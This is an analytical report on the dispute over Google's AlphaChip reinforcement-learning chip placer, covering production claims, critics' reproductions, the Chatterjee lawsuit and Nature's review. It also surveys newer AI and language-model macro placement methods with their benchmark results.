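Google has sent dozens of AlphaChip's layouts for manufacture, while outside researchers who run the public code have mostly gotten worse layouts from it than from older methods. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Google compares AlphaChip with its own engineers on confidential blocks, while the outsiders compare it with rival software on public designs. But the disagreement matters for Ricursive, because AlphaChip is the main evidence that its founders' approach works on real chips.

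### Which chips contain AlphaChip layouts

In their 2024 reply to critics, Goldie and colleagues list the deployments that Google allows them to disclose.

| Chip | Milestone | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Tape-out, August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | Tape-out, September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | Tape-out, October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor | Adoption, March 2024 | 7 |

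AlphaChip laid out a larger share of the blocks with each of these TPU generations. Google DeepMind also reports that its layouts had shorter wires on average than those of the TPU physical design team, and that the margin grew with each generation. The developers wrote in the 2024 addendum to the *Nature* paper that Google has used the method in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

In a blind comparison in May 2020, Google's engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placement programs. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts by their final measurements, and seven physical design experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had produced which layout. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against the other, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4.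 It ranked first most often, ahead of the human experts.

If the methods were equally good, a split as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time, and one as lopsided as 15 to 1 about once in 2,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for the second result. Goldie and colleagues say licence agreements prevent them from publishing a comparison with the commercial programs. They also recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after its layouts measured better.

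The best-known user of AlphaChip outside Google is the chip company MediaTek. In a statement published by Google DeepMind, MediaTek says it extended AlphaChip "in combination with the industry's best practices" for floorplanning and macro placement. Google says this improved power, performance and area. Neither company gives figures, and nobody outside MediaTek can tell how much of the gain came from AlphaChip.

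### What the production record can show

A layout must pass sign-off before it is manufactured, so AlphaChip can evidently produce usable layouts for demanding chips. The growing number of blocks laid out with it is also evidence that the TPU engineers found it useful. These engineers are responsible for the speed and reliability of chips on which Google spends billions, and they could have used their own layouts instead.

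The wirelength figures are harder to interpret. They compare AlphaChip's layout with a human layout of the same block, but Google has not published the blocks, the human layouts or the time the humans spent on them. The figures also don't show whether simulated annealing or a well-configured commercial program would have done even better.

Counting only some blocks could also inflate the averages. Suppose two methods are equally good, but the wirelength each achieves on a block varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 percent. On the blocks where the first method's wirelength is shorter, it will be shorter by 3.4 percent on average. If Google's averages cover only the blocks where engineers adopted AlphaChip's layout, some of the reported advantage may come from this selection. The engineers would still have gained from having a second layout to choose from.

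Igor Markov, a placement researcher and former University of Michigan professor, suggests in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) that Google may have been "dogfooding" AlphaChip, the industry's term for using an in-house product even when it is inferior. Some blocks do not limit a chip's speed, so a mediocre layout there does little harm. Goldie and colleagues call the idea absurd, arguing that Google cares far more about the efficiency of its TPUs than about a research paper. This is a persuasive argument against the claim that Google knowingly accepted bad layouts for 25 blocks of Trillium, but it doesn't rule out that AlphaChip's blocks were easier than average. Google has not said which blocks they were.

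### The doubts inside Google

The earliest challenge came from a Google team that had to decide whether AlphaChip could become a product. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager with a doctorate in chip design software, led the work and later sued Google. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) describes a slide deck that the team circulated in the summer of 2020. In it, the team concluded that placement programs from Cadence and another vendor, called Company S in the complaint, were competitive with AlphaChip and sometimes beat human layouts. The team therefore thought it was hard to justify developing AlphaChip beyond a research tool.

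The complaint also criticises how AlphaChip's developers ran their comparisons. The vendors' programs ran on default settings, and the vendors had not installed or tuned them, while the developers adjusted AlphaChip's cost function, settings and post-processing for each design. More than a third of the runs with Cadence's program failed to finish, and the developers counted those as wins for AlphaChip. When Chatterjee's team corrected for these problems, the results were mixed.

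Chatterjee was suing Google when he made these claims, and no court has tested them. If they apply to the May 2020 study, they would weaken it considerably, because a blind ranking can't correct for a badly configured rival program. The complaint quotes a September 1, 2020 email in which his supervisor, Anand Babu, wrote that AlphaChip was "not yet a universal win across blocks" and that the two commercial programs had together taken almost as many first places as AlphaChip. Goldie replied that the team had no evidence on whether the method generalised beyond blocks from Google's AI chips, and that it was safest not to claim that it did or didn't. Goldie and colleagues later gave a more favourable account of the blind study, but Babu may have been describing a different set of runs.

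### Simulated annealing and the "Stronger Baselines" manuscript

Chatterjee, Markov and several colleagues wrote up a larger comparison in a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines". Its main rival to AlphaChip was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that starts with a complete layout and changes it a little at a time. A typical move swaps two macros or shifts one. The program keeps any move that lowers the cost, and it keeps a move that raises the cost by Δ with probability

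e^(−Δ/T)

where T, the temperature, falls during the run. At a temperature of 0.005, for example, a move that makes the cost 0.005 worse has a 37 percent chance of surviving. By the end such a move has almost none. Accepting some bad moves early lets the program escape from layouts that no single move can improve. AlphaChip never revises a macro's position within a layout, whereas annealing does little else.

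The *Nature* paper had already reported that AlphaChip beat annealing. According to Markov, the manuscript describes an annealer improved with two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and compares it with AlphaChip using equal computing resources. The tests covered 20 confidential TPU blocks and 17 public circuits taken from IBM designs, which researchers have used to compare placement programs since 2004. The improved annealer usually beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own proxy cost, and in less time. Pre-training AlphaChip had a small effect at best.

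The manuscript also tested RePlAce, an academic placer from the University of California San Diego that treats components as electric charges, which spread out while their connections hold them together. RePlAce works best on individual standard cells, but the *Nature* paper had run it on circuits whose cells were already grouped into clusters. It did much better when run on the individual cells. On one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's layout needed 60 percent more wire than RePlAce's, partly because the coarse grid had spread many small macros apart.

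Google declined to publish the manuscript. In a sworn declaration that Goldie and colleagues quote, Jon Orwant said that an independent committee at Google had found the manuscript's claims "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Orwant also said that another group had reproduced AlphaChip's results on the original data, which cast doubt on the manuscript's much weaker results for AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealer. The manuscript leaked anyway, and Cheng, Kahng and colleagues date its appearance to March 28, 2022 in a slide presentation.

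Outsiders cannot check the TPU results or the committee's grounds for rejecting them, so the manuscript is weak evidence about TPU blocks. Its results on the IBM circuits have more support. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, has tracked how placement programs perform on public circuits for more than 20 years. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, describes his chart, to which he added AlphaChip using the San Diego group's runs of Google's public code. Across 18 designs, annealing's wirelength averaged 1.17 times RePlAce's, and AlphaChip's averaged 1.35 times RePlAce's.

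These circuits are a hard test for AlphaChip because they have many macros of different sizes and little empty space. They are also old, and layouts of them are scored only on wirelength. Markov answers that half-perimeter wirelength scales with the size of the layout, so a poor result is informative for any manufacturing process. That is true of the geometry, but wirelength alone doesn't show whether signals in a TPU will arrive on time.

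### The first test by outsiders

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at San Diego published the first detailed outside test in 2023. They used three open-source designs, each in 45 nm and 12 nm manufacturing processes, and the IBM circuits. Besides annealing and RePlAce, the comparison included Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, which positions macros and standard cells together, and layouts by human experts.

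In Markov's summary of the study, Cadence's program gave the best results overall, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. AlphaChip beat RePlAce, which failed to produce a layout in two of the six main cases. On one design, AlphaChip's training took 32.31 hours, annealing took 12.5 hours, and Cadence's program took three minutes.

Goldie and colleagues replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had not tested their method. They said the group had trained AlphaChip from scratch on every design, which they compared to testing a Go program that has never seen a game. The group had also used 8 GPUs instead of the 16 in the *Nature* paper, and 26 collectors, which build trial layouts, instead of 512. In their view, it had also stopped training too soon. Of the four runs with published training curves, two were still improving at the end, and two had become unstable partway through.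 Both manufacturing processes were also much older than the sub-7 nm processes used for TPUs, on which wires become congested at a lower density.

The missing pre-training is the most serious of these objections, since learning from earlier blocks is the method's main claimed advantage. But the San Diego group had some reason to leave it out, because Google had not yet released a pre-trained network or the scripts to make one, and Google's own results on Ariane were no worse without pre-training. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the code on several examples, which the code always allowed. The two sides also describe the same meetings differently. Markov says Google engineers reviewed the study and raised no objections, while Goldie and colleagues say the engineers warned about the low computing resources and the untuned weights in the proxy cost.

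Reproducibility was a problem on both sides. Critics could not obtain the TPU blocks, and Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the 45 nm netlists used to produce its results but did not receive them.

### The test with Google's own pre-trained network

The San Diego group then repeated the work on a larger scale in an updated assessment, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch and also fine-tuned the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. They doubled the training length to 400 rounds and increased the number of collectors to 256. They kept 8 GPUs, the setup that had given AlphaChip's developers their best score.

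The designs were Ariane; BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros; and MemPool Group, a cluster of small processors with 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. The group laid out each design in 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm processes, for a total of nine cases. The 7 nm process is an open academic model that no factory runs.

The annealer also improved, running 80 copies at once and stopping nine times to restart them all from the eight best layouts. On Ariane, each copy tried about 48 million moves, and the run used a quarter of the processors that annealing had needed in the 2023 study. After each method had placed its macros, the group used Cadence's software to place the standard cells, route the wires and measure the result.

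The table gives the results for BlackParrot at 45 nm. Total negative slack is the sum of how late each late signal arrives, so closer to zero is better. One GPU-hour counts as ten CPU-hours.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, Google's pre-trained network | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
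| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −322 | – |

AlphaChip has two separate weaknesses in this comparison. Annealing minimized the same proxy cost and reached a lower value with about a twenty-fourth of the computing, so it was the better search method. The proxy cost was also a poor target. The human layout had the highest proxy cost, yet its wires were 22 percent shorter than those of pre-trained AlphaChip and its signals were much less late. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost but the worst timing, so a better search for low proxy cost would not have closed the gap with the human experts.

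Cadence's program produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in every case, by between 8 and 34 percent. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip never had less total negative slack than the human experts, who took under 12 hours per design. That result casts doubt on Google's continued use of the word "superhuman", although the experts were not working to a TPU deadline and the designs were not TPU blocks.

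Annealing's advantage is less clear for timing. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had less total negative slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, but their table shows at most five. Neither count is strong evidence, because each case was run only once. When they trained AlphaChip nine times on the 7 nm Ariane, total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. The average was −160, compared with −94 over ten annealing runs, and annealing's average wirelength was 11 percent lower. Annealing's lead is larger than the noise for this design, at least.

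AlphaChip was also unstable. Of two runs with the same settings, starting seed and machine, one could learn normally and the other fail to learn at all, so a design team would have to plan for repeated runs. Fine-tuning on BlackParrot would cost about $2,100 at the Google Cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, compared with $36 for annealing, but both are trivial next to the cost of designing a chip. The 64-hour wait for a layout is a bigger handicap. Cadence's program takes 20 minutes, so a designer using it can change the circuit and try again many times in a day.

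### Which objections the new test answers

Cheng and colleagues list the criticisms of their 2023 study and conclude that their new work resolves all of them. It resolves much of the criticism, but they overstate how much.

The objection about pre-training is now much weaker, because the group used Google's own network and the rivals still won most comparisons. But in seven of the eight cases where both versions produced a layout, AlphaChip gave shorter final wires when it started from Google's network than when it started from scratch. On BlackParrot the wires were 31 percent shorter at 45 nm, 22 percent at 7 nm and 16 percent at 12 nm. These are single runs of an unstable method, but they suggest that training on TPU blocks can help with a quite different processor, and they measure the benefit in routed wire instead of proxy cost. This may be the most encouraging result in the dispute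 for Ricursive, which wants to learn from one chip how to design the next.

The group's attempts at pre-training went less well. Following a recipe from Google's developers, it made practice blocks by flipping Ariane's layout or moving its input and output points, then fine-tuned the network on the original. Training from scratch took about as long as fine-tuning to reach a good score, whereas the developers had reported that it took five times longer. With MemPool Group at 45 nm, pre-training worked with three or four practice blocks but failed with five or seven, the reverse of the *Nature* result, in which more practice blocks made the network better. These results show that the public recipe is fragile. Google recommends that a company pre-train AlphaChip on a large and varied collection of its own chips, but Cheng and colleagues could not test this because they had no such collection.

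The update is convincing on computing resources and training length for the smaller designs. With Google's 7 nm version of Ariane, the group's AlphaChip runs reached a better proxy cost than the one Google published, so a lack of computing power can't explain AlphaChip's losses there. Annealing still reached a slightly lower cost, 0.750 against 0.761, and its estimated wirelength was 14 percent lower. To test the claim about blocks with more than 500 macros, the group joined four copies of Ariane into a design with 532. Training from scratch failed on this design, but Google's network succeeded after 189 hours. Annealing got a slightly better score in 10 hours, and Cadence's program took five minutes to produce a layout with 22 percent less wire than AlphaChip's.

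The newer manufacturing processes only partly address the complaint about old test designs. Google's files for the 7 nm Ariane lack the information needed to calculate timing, and the academic 7 nm process is a model, so no public test has measured AlphaChip's final timing on a real process below 10 nm. The group also used nearly the same cost weights throughout, although Goldie and colleagues had asked for different weights on different processes. Better weights might have helped AlphaChip, but they would probably have helped annealing too, since it minimises the same cost.

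Goldie and colleagues objected that Cadence's closed program might have appeared years after their method, or copied it. The San Diego group therefore ran the program's 2019 and 2020 versions on the 7 nm Ariane, and both produced about 13 percent less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip, although their timing was worse. The group also kept the old spring model for the standard cells instead of using DREAMPlace, because it wanted to test the method of the 2021 paper. The main results may therefore understate what AlphaChip's current public code can do, and they can't show how Google's internal version performs.

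The new evidence favours Google on one issue. AlphaChip's developers had used rough positions from a commercial program before grouping the standard cells into clusters, a step the *Nature* paper did not mention. The 2023 study found that these positions improved wirelength by up to 10 percent, which led Markov to argue that AlphaChip owed part of its success to the commercial program. Goldie and colleagues tested a recent TPU block with and without the positions and found almost no difference. In the update, when Cheng and colleagues placed all the cells of the 7 nm Ariane in one corner, or gave no positions at all, AlphaChip did slightly better than with the commercial program's positions. The developers should have disclosed the step, but the current version of AlphaChip doesn't seem to need it.

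### Markov's critique and *Nature*'s review

Markov brought the complaints together in a preprint, *The False Dawn* (2023), and a later journal article. He ran no new experiments but checked "Stronger Baselines" and the 2023 San Diego study against each other and against Google's publications. Since both studies found that annealing beat AlphaChip, he concluded that the *Nature* paper had not improved on existing methods. He also notes in the preprint that no reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023.

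He also raised points that don't depend on either study. The paper's claim of layouts in under six hours excludes pre-training time. It reported final measurements for only five TPU blocks, without saying how many macros they had or how experienced the human designers were. It also claimed better timing, although the proxy cost includes no timing calculation and timing results vary widely between runs. These are fair criticisms, and the San Diego group's repeated runs support the last one.

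Markov also makes accusations that go further than his evidence. He writes of cherry-picking and of probable "data leakage", meaning that the practice blocks may have been near-copies of the test blocks. Because the blocks are confidential, leakage can't be ruled out, but that isn't evidence that it happened, and Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They also point out that Markov did not disclose in the article that he was a co-author of "Stronger Baselines" and held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software. The co-authorship matters for his argument because one of the two evaluations he presents as separate support was partly his own.

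On September 20, 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note to the paper stating that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. A commentary had introduced the paper in the same issue, and its author retracted the commentary, citing the obstacles to replication and the results of the attempts, according to Markov.

The journal then sent the paper through a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 message in which Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, said there was "little that actually needs correcting" and proposed an addendum. *Nature* published the addendum and removed the note in September 2024, and it has not retracted the paper.

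The addendum did not satisfy the critics. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that researchers could neither verify Google's claims nor call them wrong, and that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. The magazine asked Google for such results and did not get them. *Nature*'s decision means its editors and reviewers found no reason to correct or withdraw the paper. As far as the published record shows, they did not rerun the method on the TPU blocks, so the decision is little evidence of how AlphaChip compares with its rivals. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the paper's claims by anyone outside Google.

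### Chatterjee's lawsuit

Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued in California Superior Court in Santa Clara County that May. He claims Google retaliated against him for reporting what he believed was fraud. He alleges that the company's statements about AlphaChip could have misled shareholders and Company S, with which Google was discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million. He says Google fired him after he announced he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board.

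Google argued that this was a disagreement between scientists about how best to design chips, and therefore an internal matter. Goldie and colleagues quote a sworn declaration filed in the case, in which Courtney Laster said that Chatterjee told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee argued in his complaint that Google had admitted in its filings to disciplining and dismissing him for raising his concerns.

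In July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss the claims of retaliation and wrongful termination, as Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reports. He wrote that Google was wrong to assume that an internal personnel matter can't also be a report of unlawful conduct. Google had earlier won dismissal of other claims and could still contest the ruling at a hearing. At this stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. Chung did not find that Google had committed fraud or that AlphaChip performed worse than the company said.

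### The points in dispute

| Question | Evidence from AlphaChip's developers | Evidence from critics | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it beat human designers? | Shorter average wires than the TPU team's layouts in three generations; most first places in the 2020 blind study | Human experts matched or beat its timing in all nine public cases | How strong Google's human layouts were, and how engineers picked the blocks |
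| Does it beat commercial placers? | 13 wins to 4 and 15 to 1 on TPU blocks | Chatterjee alleges a badly configured comparison; Cadence's program used less wire in all nine public cases | The result on TPU blocks if the vendors tuned their own programs |
| Does it beat simulated annealing? | Goldie and colleagues say better settings reversed the "Stronger Baselines" result | Annealing reached a lower proxy cost in six of nine cases, with far less computing | The result on TPU blocks; timing on public designs is mixed |
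| Does pre-training help? | Faster training and better proxy costs on TPU blocks and Ariane | Google's network shortened wires in seven of eight cases, but the public recipe often failed | The benefit of pre-training on a large, varied set of a company's own chips |
| Did it depend on a commercial program's starting positions? | Almost no difference on one TPU block | Up to 10 percent in 2023; no benefit in the update | How much the step affected the 2021 results |
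| Did Google misrepresent the results? | *Nature* reviewed the paper again and let it stand with an addendum | Chatterjee and Markov allege selective reporting | The 2023 court ruling let Chatterjee's claims proceed without deciding whether they were true |

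## Other ways of placing blocks with AI

Since AlphaChip, researchers have tried other ways to place macros with AI. Some ask a general-purpose model such as Gemini or Claude where the macros should go. Others train a model on human experts' layouts, or train a network to predict a layout's final timing and then adjust the layout to improve the predicted timing. VeoPlace, PPAPlace and three other methods published in 2026 all beat at least some conventional programs, but their developers did not test any of them against AlphaChip. The evidence on whether the founders' original method still leads is therefore indirect.

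### Wirelength and final timing

All these groups face the same problem with proxies as AlphaChip's developers, because a layout that scores well on a quick estimate can turn out slow.

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) introduced ChiPBench, a benchmark that takes macro layouts through the rest of the design flow and measures the final power, performance and area. The study tested six AI placers on 20 circuits. According to Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, all six did worse than Hier-RTLMP, the conventional macro placer in the open-source OpenROAD tools. The correlation between the macros' wirelength and the slack of the slowest path was only −0.08. However, ChiPBench is not a demanding test of macro placement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlaceReasoner-Beta* that about half of its circuits have no macros and its floorplans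 are only around 30 percent full, compared with 60 to 70 percent in practice.

Chen and Han looked for the earliest stage at which an estimate becomes reliable. They took ten ChiPBench circuits, made 20 layouts of each by varying Hier-RTLMP's settings, and ran all 200 to the end of the flow. They then measured the correlation between each stage's ranking of the layouts and the final ranking by worst slack, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

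| Estimate | Average correlation with final ranking | Average time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | under 1 minute |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the final result) | 3.7 hours |

Global routing chooses the regions each wire will cross, and detailed routing gives it an exact path. Global routing alone provides most of the information about final timing in about a twentieth of the time.

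Wirelength is more useful than the first row suggests. All 200 layouts came from one competent placer, so none was likely to be very bad. *See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares routed layouts of the Ariane processor from six different methods. Ranking the methods by routed wirelength gives almost the same order as ranking them by total negative slack, with a correlation of 0.89. The method with the longest wires had about three times as much negative slack as the one with the shortest. Six methods on one design are a small sample, but the two results are consistent if wirelength can be used to identify poor layouts but not to choose among good ones.

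### VeoPlace: suggestions from a vision-language model

VeoPlace, developed at Harvard and Google DeepMind, uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to guide a separate placement program. Two of its developers, Ebrahim Songhori and Joe Wenjie Jiang, also co-authored the 2021 AlphaChip paper.

VeoPlace gives the model pictures of up to 25 earlier layouts, with their macro coordinates and scores. The model suggests a rectangle for each macro, up to 256 macros, and each query returns eight sets of suggestions. The placement program makes eight layouts with the suggestions and eight without, and adds all 16 to the pool of examples. A full run makes 125 queries and 2,000 layouts. Showing the model only the best layouts worked worst, apparently because the search got stuck, so VeoPlace usually shows it a group of similar layouts that includes good ones.

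Uchendu and colleagues tried this with two placement programs. ChiPFormer is a neural network that places macros one at a time, as AlphaChip does. VeoPlace masks every position outside the suggested rectangle. DREAMPlace instead moves all the components together to reduce a single total cost. VeoPlace adds a third term to that cost:

wirelength + λ × density + λ_A × (sum of squared distances between macros and their suggested positions)

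The new term pulls each macro toward its suggested position, but DREAMPlace can leave the macro elsewhere if that saves enough wire.

With ChiPFormer, the suggestions reduced estimated wire length by 6 to 32 percent on nine of ten designs and increased it by 12 percent on the tenth. The gains with DREAMPlace were smaller, ranging from 0.5 to 4.4 percent and averaging less than 2 percent on eight large contest circuits with between 99 and 1,629 macros. A run took 31 to 108 hours on one GPU, whereas DREAMPlace alone makes a layout in one to three minutes. Nearly all of that time went into making 2,000 layouts, while Gemini took about two hours and cost less than $7.

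The model's suggestions contain useful information. Random rectangles made the wires 5 to 50 percent longer than in DREAMPlace's own layouts, and running DREAMPlace 4,000 times without suggestions was barely better than running it 2,000 times. But the suggestions' usefulness doesn't seem to depend on vision. When Uchendu and colleagues removed the pictures, or attached them to the wrong layouts, the wirelength changed by less than 0.8 percent. Giving the model only the pictures also worked about as well as giving it both pictures and coordinates. A small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters matched Gemini.

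Uchendu and colleagues also measured the final timing of four 45 nm designs. VeoPlace with DREAMPlace had or tied for the best total negative slack on all four, but only one result is informative. On the version of Ariane with 133 macros, the suggestions reduced total negative slack from 645 to 549 nanoseconds, although the wires became slightly longer. On two other designs, nearly every method got the same result. On the last, a four-core processor, every method missed the clock target by about 150 nanoseconds on the slowest path, which points to a problem with the target or the circuit rather than the layouts.

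### Learning the reward from experts

Chen and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei kept AlphaChip's reinforcement learning but replaced its hand-written reward with one learned from finished layouts. For each of two designs, they collected 50 layouts made with an expert's help.

A finished layout doesn't record the order in which the expert placed the macros. Chen and colleagues assume an order and replay the layout one macro at a time, so each step becomes an example of where an expert would put the next macro. They then learn a reward from these examples in two ways. The preference version compares the expert's position with a random legal one and trains a network to increase the average of

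log σ( r(expert's position) − r(random position) )

Here r is the reward and σ converts the difference into a probability. A difference of 2, for example, means that the network gives the expert's position an 88 percent chance of being the better one. The demonstration version learns the long-term value Q of every possible move, so that the expert's moves come out as likely choices. It then calculates the reward as

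r = Q(move) − γ × V(resulting layout)

where V is the value of continuing from the resulting layout and γ is a discount on the future. Both versions give a reward after every macro, unlike AlphaChip.

The preference version matched experts almost perfectly on the designs it had trained on, and it chose the expert's position 99 percent of the time on a design closely related to one of them. Its rate fell to 9 percent on a quite different circuit, no better than a random scorer. The demonstration version scored 38 percent on that circuit, down from 78 percent on its training design. These drops are a reason for caution about Ricursive's plan to learn across chips.

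Chen and colleagues compared their rewards with MaskPlace, which uses the same network but rewards short wires. These are the results for the Ariane design from which they learned one set of rewards:

| Layout | Routed wire (metres) | Worst slack (ns) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskPlace | 7.21 | −1.28 | −3,760 |
| Learned from preferences | 9.16 | −1.17 | −3,147 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 8.91 | −1.15 | −3,067 |
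| Human expert | 7.71 | −1.04 | −2,767 |

MaskPlace had the shortest wires and the worst timing, so wirelength can be a poor guide to timing even when layouts differ considerably. The demonstration version closed about 70 percent of the gap in total negative slack between MaskPlace and the expert, although it used more wire than either.

On seven circuits that the reward network had not seen, the demonstration version ranked first on average among five methods for routed wirelength, congestion and total negative slack. It ranked third for worst slack, behind the preference version and EfficientPlace, which combines reinforcement learning with tree search.

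### PPAPlace: following the slope of predicted timing

Chen and Han, at the University of Alberta, based PPAPlace on their finding about global routing. They made 500 layouts of each of ten circuits, ran them through global routing in about 63 hours, and trained a network to predict timing from a layout. The network combines a graph of the macros and their connections with a 64 × 64 map of how crowded each part of the block is.

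The network is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how the prediction would change if any component moved slightly. This slope gives the optimiser a direction, so it doesn't have to try moves at random:

new position = old position − step size × slope

Some layout measures have to change before this works. The width of a net's bounding box, for instance, depends on a maximum, which ignores every component except the outermost one. PPAPlace substitutes a smooth version. For two positions a and b, a simple form is

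smooth maximum = ln(eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = 10 and b = 12, this gives 12.13 instead of 12. The component at 12 gets 88 percent of the slope and the one at 10 gets 12 percent, so optimization can move both.

PPAPlace adds the predicted worst slack and total negative slack to the function that DREAMPlace minimizes, reversing their signs so that a lower value means better timing. DREAMPlace first runs for 200 rounds without these terms to reach a reasonable layout, and then their weight gradually rises. The whole process takes less than a minute, compared with 24 seconds for DREAMPlace alone. A second program can then move the macros in up to 30 more small steps.

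Chen and Han tested the combined method on five circuits outside the training set and measured timing after detailed routing. On average, PPAPlace reduced worst negative slack by 22 percent and total negative slack by 51 percent compared with Hier-RTLMP, with almost the same power. DREAMPlace on its own had the shortest estimated wires of the earlier methods, but its worst negative slack was 61 percent higher than Hier-RTLMP's and its total negative slack 92 percent higher. The closest earlier method was Re²MaP, which uses hand-written cost functions and no learning. It reduced worst negative slack by 11 percent and total negative slack by 39 percent compared with Hier-RTLMP, although those figures come from another study that placed the standard cells differently.

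Three of the five test circuits are closely related to circuits in the training set. PPAPlace reduced total negative slack by 59 percent on those three and by 38 percent on the other two. In a separate test, Chen and Han left each circuit out of the training set in turn and used the network to rank that circuit's layouts. Their correlations imply that it put between 54 and 64 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The lowest figure was for a neural processing unit, the only AI processor in the set.

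The predicted slope is also only roughly right, pointing about 58 degrees away from the direction that would have improved worst slack most. On one circuit, the true timing began to worsen after 22 steps because the layout no longer resembled those in the training data. Any learned estimates in Ricursive's fast tools could fail in the same way.

### Language models that place macros or write placement algorithms

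PlaceReasoner-Beta gives a language model more control than VeoPlace does. Li and colleagues use four agents, each a copy of a vision-language model. In the main tests the model was Claude Opus 4.8, with no extra training. The first agent proposes five layouts from a picture of the floorplan and a list of macros and connections. The second checks spacing and whether the macros' pins face the cells they connect to, and an ordinary program removes any small overlaps that remain. The third examines the layout after the standard cells are in place. The fourth reads the routing results and can request up to four more rounds of changes. All four share written placement rules, such as keeping macros near the edges, and scripts for running the design tools.

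Li and colleagues built a benchmark from eight open designs with 10 to 132 macros, each in a square and an elongated floorplan about 60 percent full. They ran PlaceReasoner-Beta, DREAMPlace 4.0, ChiPFormer, simulated annealing and RTL-MP, a placer that follows the structure of the RTL, and reported each method's best result from five runs. On the square designs, PlaceReasoner-Beta had 58 percent less total negative slack on average than the best other method for each design. It was also the only method that routed all eight elongated designs with no more than two violations of the manufacturing rules.

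Reporting only the best run hides how unreliable the individual layouts are. Of the 80 layouts that PlaceReasoner-Beta proposed, 68 completed routing and only 42 had no rule violations. For the square version of Ariane, two of five completed routing. The chosen one had a total negative slack of −0.35 nanoseconds, while the other's was about −468 nanoseconds, judging by the reported average. Choosing the best layout is a legitimate part of the method, but it requires routing many bad ones. The reported time of about 12 minutes per design covers only the language model's work, and a single pass through routing and timing repair can take hours. The fourth agent also revises its layouts after seeing routed results, which the rival programs don't do.

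The results seem to depend heavily on the written rules as well as on the choice of general-purpose model. Removing the rules and scripts worsened total negative slack on the elongated Ariane from −0.08 to −2,650 nanoseconds. Without pictures, three of the elongated designs failed to route. Pictures may matter more here than in VeoPlace because the model has to choose exact positions and orientations, with no conventional placer to correct it.

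*MAGE* (2026) describes a similar system by Andrew Kahng, Sayak Kundu and Bodhisatta Pramanik. Kahng and Kundu also worked on the San Diego tests of AlphaChip. *MAGE* reports better final timing than academic and commercial rivals on 45 nm and 12 nm designs, and macro arrangements at least as orderly as those of human experts, with similar wirelength and power. Agents that operate the rest of the design flow take the same approach.

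A language model can also do its work before a design project starts. In *MacroAgent* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.0 Sonnet writes algorithms for one narrow step, removing the overlaps that DREAMPlace leaves between macros. Each algorithm draws an outline around a group of similar macros. Conventional software fills the outline with a grid of slots, assigns the macros to slots so that they move as little as possible, and separates neighbouring groups. The model wrote 110 algorithms in less than a day, revising earlier ones after seeing their results, and the researchers kept eight. Designers can run these eight in seconds without a language model.

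The aim is a tidier layout with fewer narrow channels between macros. Jiang and colleagues estimate the smallest possible number of channels for n macros as

2 × ⌊√n⌋ − 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. For Ariane's 133 macros this is 20. DREAMPlace's layout scored 0.13 on a scale that divides the minimum by the actual number, which implies about 150 channels. MacroAgent's scored 0.67, or about 30.

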